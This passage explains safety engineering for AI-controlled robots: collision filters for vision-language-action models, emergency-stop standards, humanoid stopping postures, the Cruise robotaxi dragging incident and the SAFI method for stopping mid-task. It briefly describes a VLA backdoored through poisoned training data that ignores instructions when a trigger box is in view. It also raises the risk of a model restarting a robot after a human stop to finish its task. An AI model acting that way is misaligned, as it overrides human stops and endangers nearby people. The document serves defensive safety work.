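The VLM receives the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. A separate detector finds the carton in the image, and depth cameras supply its position and shape. The software wraps the carton in the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains all the measured points, and puts another ellipsoid around the robot's gripper. The barrier function is the gap between the two ellipsoids. At each step, the filter looks for the command that satisfies the rule and is closest to the VLA's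 own.

Hu and colleagues tested the system in 1,600 simulated attempts at 16 tasks, with obstacles placed near the target or directly in the arm's path. When the robot could move its gripper but not rotate it, it avoided collisions in 77.9% of attempts with the filter and 18.7% without. With rotation, the figures were 68.9% and 17.1%. The filter took about a third of a millisecond per step, far less than the VLA takes to produce its commands.

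Task success also rose, from 50.9% to 68.1% without rotation and from 57.8% to 67.5% with it. An unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target object. The filter is therefore easier to justify to a developer than the supervisors that lowered success in Anthropic's tests. But on the longest tasks, success with rotation fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, and the VLA then behaved erratically.

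The developers proved that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the VLM has named the right object and the ellipsoid encloses it, but the robot still had a collision in 22% to 31% of attempts. Sometimes the VLM picked the wrong obstacle or the detector put it in the wrong place. To remove stray readings, the software also discards the fifth of the measured points furthest from the object's centre, which can leave part of the object outside the ellipsoid. The proof covers only the gripper, so the elbow could still knock something over.

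### Obstacles that move

A VLM is too slow to check the scene before every command, so filters of this kind usually identify the obstacle once, at the start. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, tested what happens when the obstacle then moves. They extended the same benchmark with obstacles that took 1.5 seconds to travel between two points, moving more slowly than the arm. Their comparison filter received the obstacle's exact starting position from the simulator, which is more accurate than anything a VLM could provide, but it received no updates after that.

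| Share of attempts with a collision (average of four groups of tasks) | Obstacle stays still | Obstacle moves |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82% | 76% |
| Position fixed at the start | 21% | 71% |
| Position updated at every step (KNOWS) | 27% | 27% |

The filter that used the obstacle's old position was nearly useless once the obstacle moved, because its calculations, though still correct for that position, kept the robot away from the wrong place. KNOWS, the filter by Park and colleagues, follows every object with a fast tracker and takes 49 milliseconds per step, just within the 50 available.

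KNOWS identifies the object the robot is supposed to touch from the VLA's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image currently influence its output. This saves the time it would take to ask a VLM. The filter treats the object with the most attention as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If no object clearly stands out, it treats all of them as obstacles.

KNOWS uses the VLA's attention to identify the target, which breaks the rule that a check must not depend on the model it checks. If the VLA mistakes a glass vase for the cup it is meant to pick up, its attention goes to the vase, and the filter removes the vase from the list of things to protect. KNOWS is good at preventing the arm from brushing against things on its way to a target, but it can't correct a wrong target. Its tracker looks for movable objects, so a hand reaching across the table would need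 a separate detector.

### Coffee above a laptop

Even with perfect position data, a purely geometric filter would allow some dangerous movements. If the kitchen robot carries a full mug of coffee 30 cm above a laptop, nothing is about to collide, so h stays positive. The coffee could still spill onto the laptop, but the filter has no information about liquids or electronics.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter that adds this information. Their software makes a three-dimensional map of the scene and labels the objects in it. It then gives a language model the name of the object in the gripper and the names of the objects around it, and the language model returns three kinds of restriction:

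- places to avoid, such as the space above a laptop when the robot is carrying water;
- objects to approach more slowly, which the filter enforces by reducing α;
- limits on rotation, so that the robot keeps a full cup upright.

The filter needs a shape for each forbidden place. For "above the laptop", the software copies the laptop's measured points, moves the copy up beyond the robot's reach, and fits a smooth surface around both sets. The filter treats the resulting column of space over the laptop as solid and keeps the gripper out of it. If the robot is holding a dry sponge instead, the language model lists no such restriction, so the gripper may pass over the laptop.

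The researchers demonstrated the filter on a real arm in a kitchen, with both learned policies and a remote operator. The filter checks every command, whatever its source, so it can also protect against a person's mistakes. *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gu, Cheng and Gao, 2026) extends the idea by combining a similar filter with a VLA that controls two arms. *From Words to Safety* (2025) also extends it, turning safety rules in ordinary language into limits for a robot that drives around.

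These filters bring a learned model back into the safety check. The labelling software that Brunke and colleagues used assigns each object the closest match from a fixed list, so an object missing from the list always gets a wrong label. If it labels a laptop as a book, the language model may not produce a rule to keep coffee away from it, and the filter will then allow the spill even though all its equations are satisfied. A safety-rated function requires a known rate of such failures per hour of operation, and nobody can state one. Using a language model from a different developer reduces the risk of shared errors, but both models may have been trained on similar data, and both depend on the same camera.

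This is a good reason to combine a semantic filter with other limits, but not to leave it out. A developer can arrange the layers so that the learned part only adds restrictions and never removes any. The speed cap and the independent person sensor then still apply whatever the language model outputs. If the model fails to recognise the laptop, the coffee may ruin it, but the arm still slows down for a child. Similarly, the VLM in VLSA can do little damage because the robot starts with no protected obstacles and the VLM only adds one. A wrong choice mostly leaves the robot as unprotected as it was before.

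Keeping a safety filter independent of learned models is harder when the robot has to touch something. A filter that forbids all contact would stop a robot from picking up a mug, so some part of the system has to exempt the mug, and identifying the mug takes a learned model. The exemption can still exclude people. If an independent sensor detects a hand beside the mug, the limits for the hand should apply even when the vision-language-action model directs the robot straight toward the hand.

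Extra restrictions can also leave the robot with no permitted movement. For example, a robot holding a full mug may stop where it is if there is a laptop on one side, a candle on the other and a person in front.

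## What must an emergency stop do?

A robot that halts because its motion filter finds no permitted movement can start again as soon as the filter finds one. A person who wants the robot to stop and stay stopped needs a separate control, usually a red button on a yellow background. *Safety of machinery* (2015), the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action stop the machine in every mode, whatever else it is doing. The machine must then stay stopped until somebody deliberately resets it. People should also be able to press the button without first considering the consequences. This is hard to achieve with a legged robot that falls when it loses power.

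### From the button to the brakes

When someone presses an emergency stop button, it latches down until a person twists or pulls it out again. Pressing it also opens two electrical contacts. Current normally flows through both, and the safety controller stops the robot when that current is lost. A broken wire or loose plug also cuts the current, so these common faults stop the robot instead of disabling the button. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, notes in its guide to industrial robots that unplugging a hand-held control panel stops the whole installation for this reason, unless engineers add a temporary bypass.

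The button has two circuits because one could fail without anyone noticing. If a contact in one circuit welds shut, the other can still stop the robot. The safety controller is separate from the computer that plans the robot's movements. In the design DGUV shows, the controller has two processors that compare their data and control the switch that supplies power to the motors. A return signal indicates whether the switch opened.

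Without power, the motors can't produce torque, but gravity and momentum can keep the arm moving. Many arms therefore have spring-loaded brakes that electricity holds open, so a power cut applies them. The total stopping time is the system's reaction time plus the braking time. Braking takes longer with a heavy load, at high speed or with the arm stretched out. Manufacturers of industrial robots have to publish stopping times and distances, but DGUV warns that these are only standard values and need checking on the installed robot. A kitchen robot picks up objects of unknown weight, so the check should use the heaviest one it can lift.

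### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories.

| Category | What happens | Allowed for an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once | Yes |
| 1 | The motors bring the robot to a controlled halt, then lose power | Yes |
| 2 | The motors bring the robot to a controlled halt and keep their power | No |

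The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on a risk assessment, as the motor maker JVL explains in a manual. Category 0 relies on the fewest parts, but the brakes have to absorb all the robot's motion. DGUV points out that this wears them out, which eventually makes the robot less safe. A category 0 stop may also jolt the arm enough to spill a mug of coffee.

In a category 1 stop, the motors do the braking, so their control electronics have to keep working for a moment longer. DGUV says these electronics are not usually suitable for safety functions. If they fail just as someone presses the button, the arm may coast or even speed up, so a safety-rated timer cuts the power after a set time regardless. If the timer allows half a second, a robot hand moving at half a metre per second would travel another 25 cm before the power went off, and further if it accelerated. Newer controllers also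 monitor how the robot slows down, so they can detect such a failure before the time runs out.

A category 2 stop leaves the robot ready to continue, but a faulty command could set it moving again. In *Stop Category*, the sensor maker wenglor rules it out for any stop in a dangerous situation. DGUV allows it for protective stops if a safety function monitors whether the robot stays still. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, part of a robot arm's manual, offers the same option. DGUV's rule seems better for robots that often pause near people, because the monitor can still cut the power if the arm moves.

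Some equipment should keep its power even in an emergency stop. ISO gives the example of magnetic chucks, which would drop the workpiece they hold if they lost power. The same applies to a gripper that needs power to stay closed, so the designer may have to power it separately from the arm.

### Emergency, protective and normal stops

A person triggers an emergency stop, while the machine's own safeguards trigger a protective stop, for example when somebody walks through a light curtain. DGUV requires industrial robots to have separate physical inputs for these two stops. A normal stop is for everyday use, such as the end of a shift, and should halt the robot without making it drop its load.

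The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires a safety function for the normal stop. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, one purpose is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Using the emergency stop to switch the robot off every evening may wear out the robot's brakes, and people who see the button pressed daily may no longer take it as a sign of danger.

The new edition also sets a separate default reliability level for each safety function, whereas the 2011 edition had one requirement for nearly all of them. It relaxes the requirements for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard. On 7 September 2026 the European Union listed both parts of the standard in its Official Journal, so authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows the standard meets the requirements of EU machinery law that it covers.

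ISO 10218 does not cover household robots. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of its first part, covers workplaces where the operators are working adults and excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. The same robot could therefore be covered in a factory but not in a kitchen. ISO's general standard for emergency stops is broader and applies to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

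Gemini Robotics ER 2 can halt a humanoid when someone comes close, but this doesn't replace a protective stop, because the model sends the halt as an ordinary command through the same software that moves the robot.

### A switch that a person has to keep holding

Unlike an emergency stop button, which has no effect until someone presses it, an enabling device lets a robot move only while a person holds it. Engineers use enabling devices when they have to stand close to a robot to program or test it, often with the robot's speed limited to 250 mm per second.

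Modern enabling devices have three positions, and the robot may move only while a person holds the switch in the middle one. Releasing the switch stops the robot, and so does squeezing it hard, because a frightened person may clench their hand instead of opening it. If the person then relaxes their grip back to the middle position, the robot must not start moving again.

Holding the enabling device only permits movement. DGUV requires a second control, such as a button that the engineer keeps pressed, to command the movement. DGUV also warns that this second control doesn't have to be fail-safe, so after a fault the robot could start as soon as someone squeezes the enabling device.

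A learned policy may already be sending commands when the engineer picks up the enabling device. If nothing else holds those commands back, squeezing the device starts whatever movement the policy is requesting, even though nothing is faulty. A separate start button prevents this. An enabling device is well suited to testing a new VLA because the robot stops if the engineer drops it, but it is impractical at home, where someone would have to hold it the whole time the robot was clearing the table.

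### Wireless stops

A humanoid can walk away from a stop button on the wall, so its owner may want to carry a portable one. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2017), the standard for wireless machine controls, describes two ways they can stop a machine. In an active stop, the hand-held unit sends a stop message. In a passive stop, the machine stops when it no longer receives valid messages, perhaps because the unit's battery is flat, the person has gone out of range or there is radio interference.

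For a passive stop to work, the hand-held unit has to keep sending messages even when nobody is touching it. IEC calls a message that commands no hazardous movement a "neutral frame". The machine stops if valid messages are missing for too long. With a limit of half a second, a robot walking at half a metre per second covers 25 cm before it begins to stop. A shorter limit reduces this distance, but more of the brief gaps in an ordinary radio connection will then stop the robot unnecessarily.

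The robot must not start moving again just because a lost signal returns. It must first receive a neutral frame, meaning one with no movement command. Someone who was holding down the "forward" button when the connection failed therefore has to release it and press it again. Otherwise the robot could walk off unexpectedly.

The messages also contain codes for detecting errors. Where one bit in every thousand arrives wrong, IEC allows less than a one-in-100-million chance that the receiver will accept a corrupted message as valid. (A developer can instead make all valid messages differ from each other by a minimum number of bits.)

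IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft second edition, requires an automatic stop for any wireless control with safety functions and does not allow a wireless emergency stop to be a machine's only one. This matters in a home, where someone may not be able to find the hand-held unit when they need it. National committees finished voting on the draft in February 2026.

### What changes with a learned controller

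According to DGUV's guide, an industrial robot's ordinary program does not normally meet the requirements for safety functions, so the robot needs independent, two-channel protection. This applies at least as strongly to a VLA or an orchestrating model. The emergency stop must bypass the model and any computer the model can write to, because a fault or change on any computer the stop relies on can disable it. The model's computer can still receive a copy of the stop signal, as long as it can't send anything back.

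A developer can also give the model a "stop" tool, which is useful for normal stops. But in Google's sample program for ER 2, a ten-second movement can block new images until it ends. If the model has to see a problem before it calls the tool, the stop could come ten seconds late.

Cutting the power halts the arm, but it does not erase the commands in the computer's memory. If someone presses the button halfway through one of CLIFT's 1.6-second action chunks, 0.8 seconds of movement remain. At half a metre per second, that is 40 cm of travel towards where the mug used to be. The software has to discard these commands, along with any tool calls still in progress, or the robot may carry them out when the power returns.

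The low-level controller may also still hold target angles from before the stop. If the arm has since sagged, or somebody has pushed it aside to free a trapped hand, it will jerk back towards those angles when the motors regain power. The controller should therefore replace each old target with the joint's measured angle before it applies any torque.

ISO requires that no start command take effect on the stopped machine until someone resets the stop, and that the reset itself not start the machine. This works well for a conventional program that waits for a person to press "start", but a VLA may send commands continuously. The one in VoLo sends 15 a second, so if the robot obeyed them as soon as someone reset the stop, the arm could move within 67 milliseconds, while that person's hand was still on the button. Technically, the VLA's command would have started the robot, not the reset, but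 the danger to the person would be the same.

After someone releases the emergency stop button, DGUV requires a second action, on a separate start device, to restart the machine. With a learned controller, only a person should be able to operate that device. If the restart is also available as a software function, an orchestrating model may call it to finish its task.

The model also needs a signal that a person stopped the robot. Otherwise it may treat the arm's failure to reach the sink as an error and repeat the movement command. A clear signal should prevent some of these mistakes, but the model may still respond badly. In the RoboDojo study, GPT-6 Astra usually couldn't continue after a protective stop.

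The message should give the time of the stop and the interrupted step, and warn that the scene may have changed. Somebody may have taken the mug out of the gripper, moved the knife or lifted a child onto the worktop. The software should send new images before it accepts another plan, and clear any earlier images that the VLA uses as memory. ISO already requires the instructions to tell people to inspect the machine before resetting it. With a household robot, they should also check the surroundings, because they may notice something the cameras can't see.

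### How often may a stop fail?

Engineers rate safety functions by performance level, from a (the lowest) to e (the highest). Each level limits the average rate of dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to work when needed. If a button stops the robot for no reason, that doesn't count as a dangerous failure.

Engineers can choose a level using a decision tree in DGUV's guide. The choice depends on whether an injury could be permanent, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. A kitchen robot that handles knives and hot oil could cause permanent injury, and the family is near it every day. This leads to level d if people can get out of the way under some conditions, and to level e if they hardly can, which is probably the case for a toddler.

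| Safety function | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| Level a | fewer than 100 |
| Level b | fewer than 10 |
| Level c | fewer than 3 |
| Level d | fewer than 1 |
| Level e | fewer than 0.1 |
| Doosan Robotics' protective stop (level d) | 0.463 |
| Doosan Robotics' emergency stop (level e) | 0.0287 |
| Learned stop that misses 1% of demands, with one demand an hour | 10,000 |

The last row comes from a simple calculation. Suppose a VLM has to stop the robot once an hour on average and fails to do so 1% of the time:

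1 demand per hour × 0.01 failures per demand = 0.01 failures per hour

Level d permits fewer than 0.000001 failures per hour, and the learned stop fails about 10,000 times as often. That ratio depends on how often the robot needs to stop, but if it needed to stop only once a day, the failure rate would still be about 400 times the limit.

One per cent is also a generous assumption. On EmbodiSafety, Claude Opus 5.5 failed to call a person in almost 10% of the situations that needed one, though that is a different decision from stopping the robot. To stay within level d at one demand an hour, a model would have to miss fewer than one demand in a million. Testers would need about three million realistic demands in a row without a miss to show this with 95% confidence, and would have to repeat the tests after retraining the model.

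The comparison isn't entirely fair to the VLM. The ratings for Doosan's stops cover equipment failures, such as a stuck contact, and assume that somebody presses the button or that a sensor detects the person. The VLM has to decide when to stop, which is harder. It may also detect hazards that a light curtain cannot, such as a pan that is about to catch fire.

IBF Solutions reports that the new ISO 10218 sets a default of level d for the protective stop but only level c for the emergency stop. This makes sense if the safeguards are supposed to stop the robot before anyone has to reach for the button. Doosan's emergency stop is two levels better than the emergency-stop default.

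### What a button cannot do

ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure and forbids designers from using it as a substitute for other safeguards. Even a perfectly reliable button works only if a person is present, sees the danger and presses it in time.

*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes two early deaths in which these conditions were missing. In 1979 an automated transfer vehicle at a Ford factory in Michigan struck Robert Williams from behind and killed him instantly, and no one found him for half an hour. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a safety fence and accidentally activated the robot arm he was trying to repair. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada's colleagues didn't know that and could only watch until someone switched it off.

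A family probably has less training than those factory workers, and the robot may be working while everyone is in another room. Even a parent standing nearby may be too slow to stop a mug half a second from a child's face. The button is more useful when the danger develops slowly, or when the robot has already hit something and is still pushing.

Deciding where to put the button is also difficult. DGUV requires one at every place of operation, where people can easily see and reach it, but a household robot works all over the house. A button on its chest goes wherever the robot goes, but a person may have to reach past the moving arms to press it.

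An emergency stop affects only the equipment connected to it. If a robot has lit a gas burner and left a cloth beside it, pressing the button stops the arm but leaves the gas on, so somebody has to turn off the burner by hand.

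## What if stopping is itself dangerous?

A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls when they lose power. Pressing an emergency stop that cuts power can therefore replace the original hazard with a falling robot, possibly right beside the person who pressed the button.

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) gives the average humanoid's height as 163 cm and its weight as 66 kg. A rigid pole of that height, starting five degrees from vertical, hits the floor after about 1.2 seconds, with its top moving at nearly 7 m/s. A robot without power may slump at the knees instead and land less hard, but it can still trap anyone underneath. Prather and Keller mention pets, toddlers and elderly people, who are the least likely to get out of the way in time.

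Agility Robotics, an American company, makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit. Its *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier Digit that relied on a safety controller outside the robot and fell over if communication between the two failed. Stopping a machine when its safety signal disappears is normally good practice, but a robot that can't stand without power may fall whenever there is a radio fault.

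Agility later put a safety controller inside its humanoid robot Digit and added a category 1 stop. The motors keep their power until Digit can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

This makes a fall less likely, but the stop now depends on many more parts. On a bench-mounted arm, a dead battery, a broken wire and a crashed computer can all lead to the same safe state, because the brakes close by themselves. A humanoid needs its battery, motors, joint sensors and balance software to keep working for another second or two, so they all become part of the safety function, even though a fault in one of them may be why somebody pressed the button.

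The time limit on the stop is also harder to set. Suppose the robot needs two seconds to reach a stable position. If the safety controller cuts the power after one second, the robot falls halfway through the manoeuvre. If the controller waits five seconds, a robot with faulty balance software can thrash about for all five. The newer controllers that monitor the stop itself would help, since they don't have to wait for the timer.

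### What the standards leave out

Prather and Keller wrote their report with other members of a humanoid study group at IEEE, an international engineering association. The group found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stay upright by themselves. For example, these standards limit how hard a robot arm may press on a person, but a humanoid can also injure someone by falling on them.

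The group found that standards organisations have no shared way to classify humanoids by type and risk, no adequate tests of whether a humanoid will stay upright in a changing environment, and too little guidance on how people and humanoids should interact. It considers stability the most urgent gap. The group suggests that the standards body ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. It also wants an accepted safety standard in place before humanoids work around the public or untrained people.

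ISO is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". These robots need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They include two-legged robots, four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. In June 2026 ISO listed the document as a committee draft, the stage at which national committees comment on the text. A public enquiry and a final vote normally follow, so the requirements can still change. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

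The draft would not cover the kitchen robot. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it refers makers of household robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482. It also leaves out hazards from loads that are themselves dangerous, such as molten metal and acids. A pan of hot oil might well count as such a load. A second part will cover fitting these robots into particular workplaces.

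Agility proposed the new standard, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, and its staff help to write it. Manufacturers commonly help develop standards because they know the most about how their machines fail, but Agility also has an interest in requirements that its own robot can meet.

### Standing, sitting and kneeling

A legged robot that has to stop can stand still, or it can lower itself into a position it can hold without power. Standing still is quicker (a second at most for the G1 in the Siemens work cell), and the robot can start work again at once. But a standing robot will still fall if its balance software crashes or somebody pushes it hard enough.

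Sitting or kneeling takes longer but gives the robot more support. A kneeling robot rests on its shins as well as its feet, so its lower centre of mass stays above a larger area. If the designers chose the posture well, the safety controller can cut the power without the robot falling. A fall from this position would also do less damage. If kneeling lowers the centre of mass from 1 metre to 0.5 metres, it halves the energy of the fall.

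On 15 September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a robot that does this (*Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, 2026). Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers. Digit 5 has sensors and AI software that detect people, and responds by moving out of the way, stopping or sitting down. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Agility calls this a seated position.

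Digit 5 stands 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kg (智东西, *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人*, 2026), almost twice as much as the average humanoid. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that humanoids with legs are still less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels. On flat floors, a wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids the danger of the robot falling when its power is cut.

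Kneeling prevents an injury only if the robot has time to finish. Suppose Digit 5 takes 0.2 seconds to detect a person and two seconds to kneel. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 3.5 metres in that time. In an open hall, the robot finishes kneeling before the person arrives. If the person comes round a blind corner a metre away, they reach a 129 kg machine that is still moving downwards, and standing still might have been safer. The choice between kneeling and standing still therefore has to depend on how far away the person is.

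Sensors in the building could give the robot more warning. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is working with the safety company FORT Robotics on systems that give its Digit robot information from beyond its own sensors, and on a hand-held unit that lets a manager stop the robot.

The robot also uses AI to detect people, which makes the AI part of the safety function. In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics argues that developers should measure how well such a model performs, detect its failures, and keep monitoring it after delivery for conditions nobody foresaw. As with Gemini Robotics ER 2, a customer would still need to know how often the model misses a person.

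Kneeling isn't always safe either. The robot's knees come forward and down with much of its weight behind them, which could injure a toddler sitting at its feet. On a staircase, it may have nowhere to kneel.

### Holding on and letting go

Stopping can cause harm even when a robot keeps its balance, because the robot may be holding something it shouldn't drop or pressing on something it should release.

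If a robot stops while holding a bottle above a table, its gripper should stay closed, and it can hold the bottle for minutes without hurting anyone. A pan of hot oil is more difficult. The robot must not let go, but it must also keep the pan level until someone puts it down. The longer the robot stands there, the more likely someone is to bump into it.

If a robot's gripper has closed on a person's finger, or its arm has pinned someone against a wall, stopping prolongs the injury. Cutting the power applies the joint brakes, which may lock the arm in place with the person still pinned. In these cases the robot needs to move, either to open the gripper or to back away.

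A single rule such as "freeze" or "go limp" is therefore wrong in some of these situations. The person pressing the stop button can't be expected to choose the right response, so the robot has to choose it based on an estimate of its own state, which may be wrong.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

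Pulling over is usually safer for a self-driving car than stopping in traffic, where it can cause another crash. But Cruise explained in a recall notice the following month that its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over would have been reasonable if the impact had been a minor one to the side, but the car should have stayed where it was after a frontal collision with a pedestrian. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software.

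The car stopped after the collision. It then moved again, in a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer, and caused further injury.

The software had two possible explanations for the impact and acted on the wrong one. A designer can reduce this danger by comparing how bad each mistake would be. Staying put after a side impact blocks a lane for a while, whereas pulling over with a person under the car can kill them. Even if a side impact is much more likely, the car should stay put unless it has good evidence that nobody is underneath. The same reasoning applies to a humanoid that feels unexpected resistance under its knee as it kneels. It should stop descending because the resistance may be a cushion but could also be a child's leg.

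### Teaching a VLA to stop partway through a task

Cruise's software switched behaviours in the middle of an emergency. Learned robot policies have a similar weakness, because developers usually test whether a policy avoids a task from the start rather than what it does when the task is half done. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the half-done case in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*.

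The experiments used OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model that completes nearly all of the simulated LIBERO tasks chosen for the tests. One task at a time was treated as forbidden, and the model was retrained in several ways to suppress it. In each test, the original policy began the task and the retrained one took over. An early takeover came ten control steps after the gripper first began to close. A mid-task takeover came halfway between that moment and the end of the task.

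One retraining method taught the robot to return to its starting position when it received a forbidden instruction. From a normal start, the retrained policy never completed any of the three forbidden tasks in one group, which included turning on a stove. But when it took over partway through the stove task, it turned on the stove in 97.5% of early takeovers and 100% of mid-task ones. In its training examples, the retreat always began before the gripper touched the stove, which may explain why the policy continued the task once the gripper was at the stove.

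The same policy never finished placing a wine bottle on a rack after a mid-task takeover. This was a perfect result if the only goal was to prevent completion, but an object fell in 65% of those attempts.

Liu and colleagues developed State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), a method that teaches the VLA what to do instead of the forbidden task.

1. The researchers first check that a simple program can stop the task safely by holding the arm still. If holding still causes a drop or lets the task finish anyway, they don't use the method for that task.
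2. They take recorded demonstrations of the forbidden task and keep all the images and the instruction. At every moment, they replace the demonstrated action chunk of eight movements with a holding command. The six numbers that move the arm become "no change", and the gripper repeats the first command from the original chunk. If it was closed on a bottle, it stays closed.
3. They train the VLA on these altered demonstrations together with unaltered demonstrations of the permitted tasks.

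The training minimises the sum of two errors:

total error = error on the holding commands + error on the permitted tasks

Each error is the average difference between the VLA's output numbers and those in the examples. Without the first part, the VLA kept completing the forbidden tasks almost every time, and without the second, it learned to hold still but also failed every permitted task.

The table compares SAFI with two of the six other methods in the study. The first two results columns show what happened after a takeover, and the last shows results for permitted tasks from a normal start.

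| Policy | Completed the forbidden task | An object fell | Completed permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| Trained to move away from the demonstrated actions | 12.2% | 16.3% | 0% |
| Trained to return to the starting position | 11.6% | 4.1% | 87.8% |
| Trained to hold (SAFI) | 1.3% | 0% | 94.6% |

The original policy's 12.1% figure overstates its clumsiness, because in one group of tasks all of its recorded falls came from successful attempts in which the object ended up in the correct basket. The bottle test is better evidence that the choice of stopping method matters. In that test, SAFI never placed or dropped the bottle.

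In the two groups of tasks where the robot was always holding something, one policy left the object an average of 3.1 cm from where it had been at the takeover. The policy that returned the robot to its starting position moved the object 27.6 cm. The robot usually kept hold of the object under both policies, but moving a hot pan that far could bring it into contact with someone.

The most useful result for other developers is that the VLA's behavior after a takeover depended on which moments the training examples covered. When Liu and colleagues taught the holding response only at moments before the gripper closed, the VLA still avoided the forbidden tasks from a normal start, but after a takeover it completed between 98.7% and 100% of the forbidden tasks. When they spread the same number of examples over the whole task, completions after a takeover fell to 0.6%. A test from the normal starting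 position would have shown no difference between the two policies.

### How far the result goes

The researchers ran all of these tests in simulation, with one VLA, eleven tasks and only one random seed for training. They chose tasks for which holding still was a suitable response. Liu and colleagues say that when an object is unstable or contact has already begun, the robot may instead need to make a controlled movement, such as putting the object down or withdrawing the hand. SAFI can't yet teach either of these.

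"No recorded drops" also doesn't rule out tilting, spilling or short falls, because a held object counted as dropped only if it fell more than 10 cm and was touching neither the gripper nor its destination. A robot that holds still for a few seconds may not keep doing so. In one task, the robot had to move a bowl that stood between a plate and a small dish. When the researchers doubled the length of this test, they recorded no drops, but the gripper was still touching the bowl at the end of only 32.5% of the attempts. With SAFI, the robot had completed the forbidden task in 37.5% of the attempts by then, up from 27.5% at the usual length.

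The simple holding program did better, as it never completed that task or lost contact with the bowl. The comparison favours the program because the researchers included only tasks on which it worked. Still, if other software has already determined that the robot should stop, it can block the VLA's commands and hold the arm still without any retraining.

SAFI is more useful when nothing outside the VLA detects the problem. A second set of tests used a VLA that an attacker had sabotaged through its training data. When a certain box was in view, the VLA ignored its instruction and moved the box to a place the attacker had chosen. It did so in 87.5% of takeovers before the SAFI training and in none afterwards. This suggests that a VLA can learn to hold in response to something it sees, but recognising one box is much easier than recognising every situation in which a child might be in danger.

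Most of SAFI's prohibitions were tied to an instruction and fixed in advance. Carrying a pan to the table is a normal task that becomes dangerous when a toddler runs in, so a developer can't simply forbid it, and the robot needs a way to interrupt the task.

### A stop for every state

A developer can start by listing the robot's possible states and choosing an approved way to stop in each. The list should describe physical conditions, such as what the gripper is holding and which feet are on the floor, because these determine what happens when the robot stops moving. Here is a short version for a humanoid carrying a pan of hot oil from the hob to the worktop.

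| State | Approved stop | What the robot must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Standing with empty hands | Stop the arms, then kneel if there is time and space | Lose power while standing |
| Fingers round the handle, pan still on the hob | Open the fingers and stop | Keep gripping, in case a person's finger is caught |
| Pan in the air, clear worktop within reach | Slow down gently, put the pan down, let go | Open the fingers in the air |
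| Pan in the air, no clear surface | Hold the pan level and sound an alarm | Kneel |
| Walking with the pan | Finish the step, stand on both feet, hold the pan level | Freeze every joint in mid-step |

In some states, the robot has no safe way to stop. If it lifts the pan with somebody's finger caught against the handle, it can't safely hold on or let go. The only remedy is to keep it out of that state, for instance by checking the force on the gripper's fingers before it lifts. A nearly empty battery also has to be dealt with in advance. If the power runs out, a gripper that stays closed without power will keep hold of the pan, but the robot will fall over with it. The robot should not pick up hot oil unless it has enough charge to finish the job and stop safely.

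How quickly to stop matters as well. When a pan slows down, the oil rises at the front edge. For steady braking, the rise is roughly

rise = radius of the pan × deceleration / g

where g is 9.8 m/s². With a pan 24 cm across and braking at 2.5 m/s², the oil rises about 3 cm, and sloshing can take it higher. If the robot brakes at 0.5 m/s² instead, the oil rises only 0.6 cm. But from a speed of half a metre per second, the gentle stop takes 25 cm, compared with 5 cm for the hard one. The robot would have to choose between spilling the oil on a child and hitting the child with the pan.

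A lower speed avoids most of this conflict. At 0.2 m/s, the gentle stop takes 4 cm. A robot carrying hot oil should therefore move slowly even when no one is near, because slowing down after a person appears uses up the distance it needs to stop.

The software that chooses how the robot stops should be much simpler than the model that plans the task. Force sensors in the fingers can show whether the robot is carrying a load, and sensors in the feet can show whether both are on the floor. An ordinary program can use these readings to look up a response in a table within milliseconds. Setting a pan down requires vision to find a clear patch of worktop, so the program should choose that response only when it already has a recent, reliable position for one. Otherwise, it should hold the pan level. Because the robot is no longer moving, a person or a remote operator then has time to decide where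 to put the pan.

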